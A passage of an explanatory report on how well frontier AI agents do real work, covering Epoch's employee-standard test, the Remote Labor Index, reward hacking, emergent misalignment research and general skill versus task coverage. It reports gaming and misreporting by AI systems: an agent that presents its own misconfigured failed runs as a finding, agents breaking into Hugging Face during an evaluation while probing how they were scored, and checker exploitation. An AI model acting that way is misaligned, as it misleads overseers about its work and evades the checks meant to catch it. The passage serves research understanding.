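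Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failing score. If an employee had submitted any of the results, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions. The models may also have met mostly the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

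In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on tokens (the units of text that models produce) too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A checker that looked only for a completed experiment and a written conclusion might have passed this work. Fable 5.1's typical failure was a chart that was too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch's designer drew a simple one.

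The next round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the employee standard. The two named models then led Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came in the same month.

The result partly reflects how Epoch chooses the tasks. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and began to automate it in its daily work. A test that drops each task once a model can do it will always show models failing the remaining tasks. The finding that none met the standard is therefore compatible with steady progress, and the chart task is one example of that progress.

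In Epoch's test, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. This would be expected if models are best at the kinds of task that have checkers. But vague tasks may be harder for new employees as well as for models, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

Agents show a similar gap on freelance work, though they are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5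 reached 6.3%.

Those three models also had better supporting software than the earlier agents, so the models themselves don't account for the whole rise. The rise is still some of the best evidence that progress extends beyond work a program can check, because no simple checker could decide whether a client would accept an animation. But a lab could have trained on similar projects with a judge model, and at 15.8%, more than five projects in six still fell below the professional's standard.

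### Whether pursuit of the score carries over

Training an agent on thousands of tasks also trains it on the faults in their checkers. Incorrect solutions that pass the checker can more easily outnumber correct ones on tasks the agent rarely solves, so reward hacking is most likely to take hold on the hard tasks that labs most want their models to learn from.

Whether a bad habit carries over depends on what the agent learns from its rewards. It could learn a trick that works on one checker and is useless elsewhere, or it could learn to look for whatever determines its score, which would apply anywhere it expects to be graded. OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

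Some researchers suspect that a model which learns to cheat on training tasks also starts to behave badly in ways unrelated to scores, which is called emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), where "production" refers to the kind of training a company uses for the models it releases. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up that work at the UK AI Security Institute. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports some emergent misalignment outside production training. They also released their code, data and model checkpoints, so other researchers can examine the trained models.

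To show that a bad habit has spread, researchers need to test the model before and after training, just as they would for a skill. They also need a comparison model trained on the same tasks with sound checkers, because reinforcement learning might change a model's behaviour even if it never cheats.

The cause is much harder to trace in a released model. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents that involved its models and couldn't identify a single root cause. It did find that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common from one production model to the next, and it suspects that newer training environments, including some designed for alignment, caused the decline. If that is right, good conduct can carry over from training tasks too. But Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed problems this severe, and the company warns that reward hacking is getting harder to reduce.

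Anthropic has since added tests, including a security exercise whose faulty set-up leaves no permitted way to succeed. The agent should stop and report this. An agent trained only on solvable tasks has no reason to learn that response, much as the agents in the Early Experience study rarely recognised requests that none of their tools could fulfil. Training on unsolvable tasks could teach agents to stop and report the problem, provided that the checker rewards an honest report.

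Fixing the checkers also helps, but perhaps less than it seems. A fix solves the problem if the agent has learned only one way to exploit the checker, but an agent that has learned to look for whatever the reward fails to cover may find another. Cursor, for instance, had to correct two separate behaviours in its coding agent.

Complaints about current models suggest the same thing, but they are weak evidence. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at solving hard problems, poor at working out what the user wanted, and inclined to pursue whatever an AI grader would value. This is a commentator's impression, based partly on other users' mostly negative reactions. GPT-6 Astra's false "finding" in Epoch's pilot experiment fits this description because it made a failed experiment look like a result. But an ordinary mistake would explain it equally well, since a rubric records flaws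 in the work but not their causes.

### General skill or wider coverage

Frontier models do much better on new tasks than the small models did, perhaps because broad training gave them general skills, such as exploring an unfamiliar program and keeping track of a long job. Alternatively, they may have trained on so many kinds of task that few tests are still unfamiliar.

The main evidence for general skill is GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. It played new games more efficiently than most people who completed them, whereas the small agents kept little of their gain in a new environment. Practice on similar games might explain the score, but because the rules differ each time, that practice would have had to teach the model how to work them out. The improvement on freelance projects also supports this view, as does Ritchie and colleagues' finding that their 122-billion-parameter model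 improved at software engineering after training only on office tasks. That finding is especially useful because the researchers knew what was in the training.

One argument that models need broad coverage of tasks in training is that labs pay for hundreds of website copies, which they would hardly do if a few were enough to teach a model to use any website. The small transfer between desktop programs in CUA-Universe supports this view, and the uneven results at Epoch are consistent with it. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, similarly expected it to do best where answers can be verified. Marcus was impressed by its ability to build symbolic models of new environments, but considered the robustness of that ability the key unknown.

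Much of this evidence is compatible with both explanations. An agent that practises in enough different environments may get better at adapting, because adapting is the one thing that helps in all of them. Wide coverage would then be how the general skill develops. How far that skill extends is unresolved, but the failures at Epoch suggest one limit. The models could work through the task and produce something in the right form, but they often misjudged its quality. A frontier model at the booking firm might likewise learn to use the screens within minutes and still confirm a booking that any employee would have questioned.

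A lab could settle more of this than anyone can with an outside benchmark. It could train two copies of a frontier model on the same mixture, except that one copy's training would leave out a family of software, such as all accounting programs. It would then test both copies on that software. The difference in their scores would measure how much the model gains from practising in those programs, and the second copy's score would measure how well it manages without that practice.
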